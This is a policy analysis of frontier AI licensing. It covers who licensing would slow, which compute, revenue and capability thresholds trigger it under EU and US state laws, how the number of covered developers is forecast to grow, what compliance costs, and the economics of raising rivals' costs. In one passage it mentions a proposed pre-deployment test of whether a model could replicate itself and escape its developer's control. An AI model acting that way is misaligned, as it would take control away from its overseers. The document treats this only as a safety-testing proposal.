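# Whether licensing frontier AI slows the leading developer or mainly followers and new entrants

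## What a frontier AI licence is and whom it might slow

A frontier AI licence is permission that a developer must obtain from a public authority before training, releasing or giving customers access to a very capable AI model. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, whether or not it has released the model. Governments have long licensed airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks, and since 2023 legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed licensing frontier AI too. US federal law does not require a licence, but in 2026 the federal government began reviewing frontier models before release on a nominally voluntary basis. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this amounts to de facto licensing, in which developers wait for government consent although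 no law obliges them to.

A licence slows the developers who have to apply for it. It can also slow people who never apply, because they see the cost and the wait and decide not to start. Most of the argument over licensing is about which effect is larger.

### Permission, as against paperwork

Licensing differs from weaker forms of regulation because an official can refuse permission in advance. Under disclosure, a developer tells the government or the public how it built and tested a model. Under registration, it enters itself or the model on an official list. In both cases it can carry on without waiting for approval. In an audit, the regulator or an outside examiner checks the developer against a standard. A developer that fails may be fined, but the model may already be on sale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes supervisors who levy fines after the fact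 from licensing authorities, which act beforehand. In practice, a licence tends to include the weaker tools, since the holder usually has to report regularly and follow safety rules to keep it.

Officials can turn a registration scheme into a licensing scheme without changing the law. In 2023 China began to require security assessments and registration for generative AI services open to the public. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, the registry started as a light formality but became a licensing regime once regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. Whether a scheme is a licence therefore depends on whether a developer can go ahead without an answer from officials, not on what the scheme is called.

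By that test, several of the best-known American proposals of late 2026 are not licences. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under both bills, a developer could start without permission, and the government would have to act to stop it.

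Anthropic, one of the leading developers, came closer to proposing a licence in June 2026, when it said government should have standing authority to block releases that fail independent safety tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The draft bill that followed looks milder. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

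Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far a framework without bill text, proposes licensing in the full sense. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a public charter and have to renew it every ten years, and that each high-risk system would need federal approval before release. The framework thus licenses the company and the product separately, which matters to a newcomer because it would need a company licence before it had anything to sell.

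*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds problems with all four. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards, which could take years to set up, and that it may concentrate the market in a handful of well-resourced companies. But the brief adds that many of these concerns apply to the other three tools. Evidence that compliance work burdens start-ups is therefore an argument against regulation in general. Licensing also makes developers wait for approval, which may be refused.

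### Before training, before release, before access

Training approval applies earliest, since the developer needs consent before it starts to train the model. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why a government might want to step in so soon. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use unreleased models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the boundary between building and deploying. Some models may never go on general sale. The conditions for approval might include security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Approval at this stage is less common in other industries, but experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and American laboratories must register to hold certain dangerous pathogens.

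Release approval comes later, when the developer has finished a model and wants to offer it to customers. It is usually compared to drug regulation, which lets a company develop a medicine for years but not sell it until it has passed the required tests.

The government can also control access customer by customer, so some get a model while others wait. The American reviews of 2026 moved in this direction. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 in stages after the White House asked it to delay a broad rollout, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned on a limited basis after a suspension.

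Who loses time depends largely on the stage at which approval is required. Requiring approval before training can stop a developer from working on the model. If approval is required only before release, the developer can use the finished model in its own research and start on the next one while it waits, but it earns nothing from customers for the model. Staged access lets it earn some of that revenue during the wait.

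### Leaders, followers and entrants

A leading developer is one whose best model is at the frontier. There are perhaps two or three at any time, and in 2026 they included OpenAI and Anthropic. A follower already trains large models but trails the frontier by months; Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, is an example. An entrant does not yet train models near the frontier and is deciding whether to begin. An example would be a start-up that has a new training method and an offer of money for one large run, but whose lawyer cannot say how long approval will take.

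Any of these firms can lose time without the frontier slowing down. The frontier advances when a developer builds a more capable model than any before it. Anthropic did this with Mythos, whose hacking abilities the White House adviser David Sacks has likened to a cyber weapon. When the government had Anthropic suspend access, customers could no longer use the model, but it still existed, so the frontier stayed where it was.

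Capabilities spread when abilities first shown at the frontier become available from more developers, at lower prices and to more users. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is an example. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models, at roughly 40% lower cost, Axios reported. Moonshot also planned to publish the trained parameters, which would make Kimi K3 an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run. Moonshot had arguably reached the frontier in front-end coding, but the larger change for most users was that they could get comparable abilities from another supplier for less money.

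### The hearing of May 2023

The dispute goes back to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing for the development and release of models above a capability threshold. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could replicate itself and escape its developer's control.

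Altman said the licensing threshold would be easiest to set by the amount of computing power used in training, but he would prefer to set it by capabilities, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted licences only for models much more powerful than those of 2023, and a different framework for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold.

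*Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how approval regulation for frontier AI might work, lists Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley as other backers of the proposal. It describes the senators' legislative framework as making a licence conditional on risk management and testing before deployment.

Senator Peter Welch then asked what could go wrong with such an agency. Altman replied that America might slow its own industry while China or another country moved faster, and that the rules might impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. These two concerns cover most of what people have said since. He said the pressure belonged on OpenAI, Google and the few others furthest ahead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, also warned of regulatory capture, with so much red tape that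 only big companies could cope.

Critics doubted Altman's motives. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* objected that it is easy for an established company with billions in support to advocate licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) also judged licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but still proposed a dedicated regulator with enforceable standards. When Altman testified again in May 2025, his message was very different from that of 2023, Fortune (2025) reported, and he urged senators to keep doing what had worked. He had stopped asking for a licence, which would be odd if he had wanted one only to keep out competitors, although a company may also drop a request that has no prospect of success.

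### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to steer the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued that this happens because a small group with a lot at stake organises and lobbies lawmakers more effectively than a large public. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added the "bootleggers and Baptists" account. Baptists sincerely objected to drink, so they supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers did not have to conspire with them to gain from the same laws, which shut their legal competitors for the day.

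The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this account to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, so an incumbent may welcome a costly rule if it costs rivals more. Lawmakers rely on incumbents' technical knowledge when they write the rules, and entrepreneurs yet to enter the market have no lobby. R Street also points to competition as a motive, since leadership at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

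That is a reasonable account of why a large laboratory might want a licence. It is weaker evidence of what the licence would do, because firms misjudge their interests and legislators change drafts. It is not evidence for or against the safety advocates' view of the danger.

### Three claims about whom a licence slows

One camp argues that licensing mainly deters new entrants. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, in June 2026 that there had been years of intense lobbying for AI laws that would lead to regulatory capture or suppress open source. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has observed that AI incumbents often write the regulation that governs them. Jai Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, criticises licensing specifically. He writes that large technology companies used a series of Senate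 forums to advocate licensing structures that would largely cut out competitors. His firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the outcome, as do the companies he criticises.

The second claim is that a licence binds only a few rich firms and so need not deter anyone else. Anderljung and colleagues would confine licensing to the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches appear inadequate. They thought that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could create excessive burdens. Anthropic's draft similarly applies only to developers that train very large models and have revenue or research spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But Anderljung and colleagues also warn that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that its designers should actively combat this. They suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations with compliance, which would be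 unnecessary if no small organisation ever needed a licence. Their claim is about a well-designed regime, and not every proposal has that design, since even small AI companies would need Jayapal's charter.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an influential adviser, makes the third claim, that licensing holds back the leaders while rivals abroad catch up. In June 2026 he argued that "an FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves American medicines, could make the US lose the AI race to China. In the interview covered by Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said the American lead was only six to nine months, so every month mattered. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, he presented it as confirmation of his warning and complained about the push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

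Kimi K3 is good evidence that a follower can be close behind the leader. But Moonshot released it only weeks after the first American delays and had presumably been working on it for much longer, so it does little to show that regulation let Moonshot catch up. It does support one part of the argument, that an American licence cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model.

Some critics make the first and third claims together. Sacks has blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture" for the controls that he says endanger the American lead. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* warns of rules that entrench one or two current leaders and block new entrants while cheap Chinese models catch up. Both claims can be true if the licence protects the leaders from domestic competitors but exposes them to foreign ones. However, the first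 depends on costs that hurt firms with little money, while the third depends on delays that hurt the richest firms.

The second claim is also closer to the third than its supporters might like. A licence that exempts everyone except the richest developers protects entrants by putting the whole delay on the leaders. Supporters may accept that delay for the sake of safety, but they then have to show either that it is short or that it does not matter much who is ahead.

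### What to ask of a proposal

Anyone judging a licensing proposal can ask five questions about it, preferably in this order, because each depends on the answers to the earlier ones.

1. Which developers need the licence, and which of their competitors, at home or abroad, do not?
2. What does compliance cost, and how much of that is a fixed compliance cost, one that does not grow with the size of the developer?
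3. How long do applicants wait, and does the first model of a new kind wait longer than those that come after it?
4. While a leading developer waits, does its own research slow down, and does another developer take over the lead?
5. Do the abilities already shown at the frontier reach other developers and ordinary users later than they otherwise would, or do they arrive anyway through cheaper and open-weight models?

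## Who would need the licence

Which developers need a licence depends on the coverage threshold, the level above which they have to apply. Legislators can set the threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They can fix that number or tie it to the largest models of the day. They can also base the threshold on tests of what a model can do, or on how much the developer earns or spends.

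Developers' budgets and methods change every few months, much faster than statutes, so a rule that covers only the leaders when it takes effect may cover a different set of firms two years later. Most of the thresholds in current law are in statutes that do not require a licence, but anyone drafting a licensing law would probably start from those thresholds.

### The lines on the statute book

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider does not need approval before releasing such a model, so this is not a licence. About 30 publicly available models had passed the threshold by April 2025, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

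California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and adds a revenue test (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers don't have to ask permission under the law, but anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

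New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, now uses the same two thresholds. The original Act counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A start-up that has raised a billion dollars, spent much of it on chips and sold nothing would therefore no longer count as large.

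One provision of the New York Act requires large frontier developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement mostly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section does not provide for officials to approve or reject a model. China's registry shows, however, that officials can turn a filing requirement into an approval process.

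The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, copies both thresholds. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in 2028. The Act does not make a release conditional on a good audit, though a bad one would embarrass the developer.

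About five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A licence with the same coverage would make the leaders and the richest followers wait for approval. On paper, it would also cover foreign developers, since the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

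### Counting developers above a fixed line and a relative one

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing power gets cheaper and more plentiful. To forecast how fast, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast had 24 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028 (90% range: 45 to 148).

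They also tried a relative threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. The median estimate stayed at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, because the threshold rises as the largest model's compute grows.

These are counts of models, but a licensing authority would want to know how many developers it has to deal with. If each covered developer releases two covered models a year, the forecast gives the following rough numbers. For the fixed lines, the number of new models in a year is that year's cumulative median minus the previous year's.

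| Coverage threshold | New models, 2026 | New models, 2028 | Developers, 2026 | Developers, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations (EU) | 32 | 48 | 16 | 24 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations (the three states) | 17 | 34 | 8 or 9 | 17 |
| Within tenfold of the largest model | 15 | 15 | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 |

In 2026 the states' fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the relative threshold, a tenth of the compute used by the largest models, cover almost the same firms, because the largest models that year are forecast to use around 10²⁷ operations. By 2028 the relative threshold is forecast to reach about 10²⁷, while the fixed threshold stays the same. The eight or nine additional developers that only the fixed threshold would then cover are followers, so a licence based on it would slow them too.

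The two-models assumption matters a good deal, because if the same firms released four large models a year by 2028, the number of developers above 10²⁶ would not rise. Kumar and Manning did expect more firms to train at the largest scale, citing newcomers such as xAI and Mistral, but a revenue test like California's would exempt some of them.

The forecast may also overestimate how quickly the number of models will grow. Crowell & Moring reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in July 2026, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That handful is close to the seven that Kumar and Manning expected for the end of 2025. But nobody outside the companies has an exact count. *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes how the research group Epoch AI, which maintains the main public database, reviews every recent release from seven developers known to have enough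 hardware, then searches benchmark results for other models that score suspiciously well. Without a reporting rule, a regulator would have to do much the same.

Growth in hardware lets followers use more computing power for training even if they gain no ground on the leaders. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a follower keeps a constant share of those chips and its largest training run grows in step, that run becomes ten times larger in two and a half years. A developer that trains at 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 would therefore cross 10²⁶ in about the spring of 2029.

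A relative threshold avoids this. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses one for its own purposes, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. But under a relative threshold, models drop out of coverage while their abilities stay the same. On the forecast above, roughly half the new models above 10²⁶ in 2028 would need no licence, although each would be at least as large as the models that worried legislators in 2025. As Kumar and Manning say, whether that is acceptable depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is hardly less dangerous because a larger one exists.

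Officials can also change a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold, but California's process is slower. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The recommendations go to the legislature, so a follower that crosses the threshold stays covered until legislators act.

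### Strong models that stay below the line

As well as using more compute, developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use these efficiency gains to argue against compute thresholds altogether. One of their examples is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

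That example is weaker than it looks, since hardly any 2024 model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o3-mini is a better example. It matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1's release, and a threshold set to cover o1 could have missed o3-mini. Reasoning models also improve when they have more time to work on a question, and the compute they use then does not count as training.

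Training compute is also awkward to measure. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run halfway through, and someone has to decide whether that compute counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit the ambiguity to keep models just under the threshold. SB 53 closes one gap by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after a model's main training run, but it does not mention training data generated by other models.

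A follower could also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Mondaq, the original RAISE Act had a separate threshold for distilled models, which covered smaller models with similar capabilities once their compute cost passed $5 million. The amended text has no such threshold.

These loopholes help followers more than leaders. A developer can often match last year's best model with less compute than the original took, but one trying to build the most capable model in the world would give up a lot by keeping its training run small. Cheaper hardware pushes followers over a fixed compute threshold, while better methods help some of them stay under it, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

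### Testing the model or measuring the firm

Testing a model's capabilities directly avoids using compute as a poor stand-in for them. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. An industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class". At first, its developer would submit it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass it to be deployed in the United States. Only this later stage would be a licence, in the form of a release approval.

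Start-ups and academics with models below the frontier would be exempt. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*, this avoids the charge of regulatory capture. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the proposal with those of Altman and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and argues that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than the big laboratories would. Both can be right, because the exemption protects a small developer only until its model reaches the frontier. The developer then has to pass the same assessment as Google, even if its model is open-weight. If the body raises its benchmarks as the frontier advances, the test will in effect be a relative line, and many followers will never reach it. If the body keeps them at the level where a model becomes dangerous, followers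 will reach that level one after another.

A capability test suits release approval much better than training approval, because a developer can estimate compute before it trains a model but cannot be sure of the model's abilities until afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers might avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding them led to regulation. An outside tester removes part of that incentive. The American reviews of 2026 under Executive Order 14409 also rely on a capability benchmark, but the benchmark is classified.

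Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather set the threshold by the firm's spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and say that the United States has five to ten firms at the frontier. Crossing the threshold would not in itself mean needing a licence. They deliberately leave open what should follow, from disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants. A firm could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be obvious among so few firms.

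The choice of trigger would decide whether the start-up with a new training method and money for a single large run needs a licence. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would put it over the fixed compute thresholds in Europe and the three states, though its lack of revenue would exempt it from the states' heavier duties. It would fall outside the spending trigger unless its whole budget exceeded $1 billion. Under Hassabis's test, it would learn whether it needed approval only after it had spent the money, which investors would presumably dislike.

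Size tests could eventually miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may one day be available well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate the models there. California's legislators similarly noted in SB 53 that smaller companies may need further legislation in future. An exemption for followers may therefore last only while people think followers' models are harmless.

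### What firms do just below a threshold

A threshold can also slow firms that never cross it, if they hold back to avoid the rules that apply above it. The best evidence comes from French labour law. Once a firm has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a minimum budget of 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and meet other obligations. France has unusually many firms just below that size.

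In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen asked whether those firms also innovate less. They first compared French firms of different sizes and found that the share of innovating firms drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms on either side of that threshold may differ in other ways, so the researchers also studied how firms responded when their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Growing markets normally lead firms to innovate more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow.

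Using a model fitted to these data, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms innovating less once they reach a certain size, and a smaller part comes from fewer firms starting up.

The loss is confined to incremental patents. Aghion and colleagues found no comparable fall in radical patents, which they identified by how often later patents cited them and how novel their wording was. They argue that a small improvement might leave a firm with 51 employees and many new obligations, whereas a breakthrough makes the firm large enough for the obligations not to matter. This result is not settled. They note that an earlier comparison across countries, by Griffith and Macartney, found that strict employment protection reduced radical innovation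 but not incremental innovation.

The 5.7% figure does not carry over to AI, because it depends on the cost of French labour rules and on an economy with many firms near the threshold. At most a few dozen AI developers are anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, so a bulge below that line would be hard to tell from chance. A French firm can also stop at 49 employees at fairly low cost, while a leading developer that kept its training runs below the line would soon fall behind.

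The reasoning about French labour law applies to AI licensing better than the number does. The developer most likely to hold back is a follower whose next model would be only slightly better than its last but would need a licence for the first time. It could train a smaller model, distil someone else's or delay the larger run. An entrant that expects to leap to the frontier has more reason to get the licence and go ahead, as does a leader already far above the licensing threshold. But a licensing authority might be more suspicious of a breakthrough than of a small improvement, a distinction that French labour law does not make. If unfamiliar models had to wait longer for approval, licensing could discourage radical work, which the French rules did not.

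A relative line should cause less of this holding back. A follower just below it this year will probably be further below it next year, once a leader has trained a larger model, so the follower has less to gain from staying small. A fixed line gives the follower a reason to stay small for as long as the line remains unchanged.

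## What the licence costs developers of different sizes

How far a developer would go to stay below the threshold depends on how much a licence would cost it. Some compliance costs would be fixed, or much the same for every applicant. Any developer would need lawyers who know the rules, and staff to write the safety documentation and answer the regulator's questions. If the licence required protection against theft, the developer would also need a secure facility. Other costs grow with the model, because a more capable model has more dangerous abilities to test for and a more popular one has more users to monitor. The authority might also charge for its review, as American drug and reactor regulators do.

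A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's budget. If two developers each pay $10 million a year, the one with a $10 billion budget spends 0.1% of it and the one with a $100 million budget spends 10%. A cost proportional to budget would take the same share from both.

Evidence from the wider American economy suggests that regulation weighs more heavily on small firms. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards counted the federal restrictions on each industry over nearly five decades. A 10% increase in an industry's restrictions was associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms, and with no similar change in the number of large ones. This correlation is modest and doesn't establish causation, and few of those small firms probably resemble a company that trains AI models.

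### What the published estimates cover

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a full frontier licence would cost. Existing figures cover reporting, documentation or testing, but not secure facilities or the cost of waiting for a licensing decision.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) comes closest to estimating what a licence would cost. The non-profit, which was arguing for stricter rules on large models, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, the toughest text then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months to test a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. It added the cost of outside evaluations and paperwork, then compared the total with what the developer would have to invest in chips, other hardware, energy and a year's labour.

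| Training compute | Investment | In-house tests | Outside tests | Paperwork | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61m | €0.36m | €0.10m | €0.36m | €0.82m | 1.3% |
| 10²⁵ | €234m | €0.48m | €0.14m | €0.36m | €0.98m | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993m | €0.64m | €0.41m | €0.36m | €1.41m | 0.07% |

Only the paperwork is strictly a fixed cost, but testing is close to one. Between the smallest model and the largest, the investment rises 33-fold while the cost of testing little more than doubles. That small increase comes mostly from The Future Society's assumption that in-house tests take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. If testing time grew in proportion to compute instead, testing the largest model in-house would cost about €36 million, or 1.8% of the investment, and the burden would be heavier for the leader than for the small developer.

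The paperwork figure goes back to the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated that a quality management system would cost about €330,000 and technical documentation €20,000 to €30,000. These estimates were for high-risk applications of AI, not general-purpose models.

American officials have estimated even less of the cost. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on this, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about $34,000 at the hourly wage that a Californian assessment used for lawyers. Three trade associations objected that the estimate was much too low, and the chief executive of a crypto-payments company suggested $570,000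 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart adds that such official estimates err in both directions. Federal auditors found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University estimated that a business's first risk assessment under California's privacy rules would take 120 hours, or about $6,800. There seems to be no comparable estimate of what developers will spend to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act.

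A leading developer already does some of the work a licence would require, so it would pay only for the rest, while a new entrant would have to build everything from scratch. For each safety measure in a draft of the EU's code, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* lists what more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already say or promise in their public documents.

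### A licence at $50 million a year

Since the published estimates cover so little, suppose that a licence costs every holder $50 million a year. That is about thirty times The Future Society's total for the largest model, enough to include a secure facility and a permanent compliance department. The licence would cost 0.25% of a $20 billion budget, 2.5% of a $2 billion budget and 25% of a $200 million budget.

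Real budgets give a similar picture. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. These numbers come from leaked accounts, but *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter confirmed the audited figures to the Financial Times. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times its 2024 spending, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. For a smaller developer, the table uses The Future Society's estimate of the investment behind a model trained with 10²⁵ operations.

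| Developer | Spending | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and development, 2025 | $19.18bn | 0.26% |
| OpenAI, research and development, 2024 | $7.81bn | 0.64% |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.33bn | 0.68% |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, 2024 | about $2.4bn | about 2% |
| Developer of one model at 10²⁵ operations, 2023 | €234m | about 20% |

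The rows measure slightly different things, but the gaps between their figures are too large for that to matter much. The rows also show how quickly a fixed cost falls as a share of a growing company's budget. The licence would have taken about 2% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2024 and less than 0.7% a year later. If a follower's budget stayed flat, the licence would take the same share each year.

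### How expensive a licence would have to be to slow a leader

In 2025, $50 million was about one day's research spending at OpenAI. To estimate the effect of a more expensive licence, suppose that a leader pays for it entirely from its research budget, and that this budget keeps growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, as OpenAI's did from 2024 to 2025. If the licence costs c a year, the leader needs a total budget of B + c to have B left for research, so it reaches that level of research spending a little later than it would have without the licence. The delay in years is ln(1 + c/B) ÷ ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor.

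For a developer with OpenAI's 2025 budget, a licence costing $50 million a year would delay research by about a day. The delay would be ten days at $500 million, about six weeks at $2 billion, and about three months at $5 billion. David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, so a leader would probably start to rethink its plans if the annual fee reached the low billions. The delay also depends on how fast research budgets grow. If they grew by only half each year, a $2 billion licence would delay the leader by nearly three months.

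A leader could also pay without cutting research. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by the blogger Zvi's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company in that position would be very unlikely to cancel a training run to save $500 million.

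If each model needed its own $50 million licence, a leading developer would pay for its flagship but might cancel a cheap variant that few customers would buy.

### When a leader gains from a costly rule

A leader can even gain from the rule if it costs competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out the condition for this using a model of a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm sets the price, and each small firm produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The dominant firm then serves the remaining demand, called its residual demand.

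If a rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms produce less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell as much as before at a higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

How much the price rises depends on how strongly customers and small firms respond to price changes. Let e be the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%), s the elasticity of the small firms' supply (the percentage by which their output rises when the price rises by 1%), and m the dominant firm's market share. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, a small increase in the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by that increase divided by 1 + e/(s(1 − m)). With a 60% market share, a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 2, each extra dollar of cost raises the price by 44 cents. The dominant firm therefore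 gains if the rule adds less than 44 cents to its own average cost for each dollar it adds to the small firms' cost per unit.

Salop and Scheffman give an industry-wide wage agreement as an example of how dominant firms can raise their rivals' costs. The agreement raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for the dominant firms, which relied on machinery. Salop and Scheffman add that a compulsory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Unlike a price war, raising rivals' costs doesn't require the dominant firm to lose money first.

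Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional literature on raising rivals' costs is about variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed licence cost does not make it more expensive for a follower to answer another question, so a follower that stays in the market has no new reason to raise its prices. The leader gains only if the cost drives some followers out or keeps entrants away, and Salop and Scheffman allow for both. Monitoring costs that grow with use, however, could raise prices directly.

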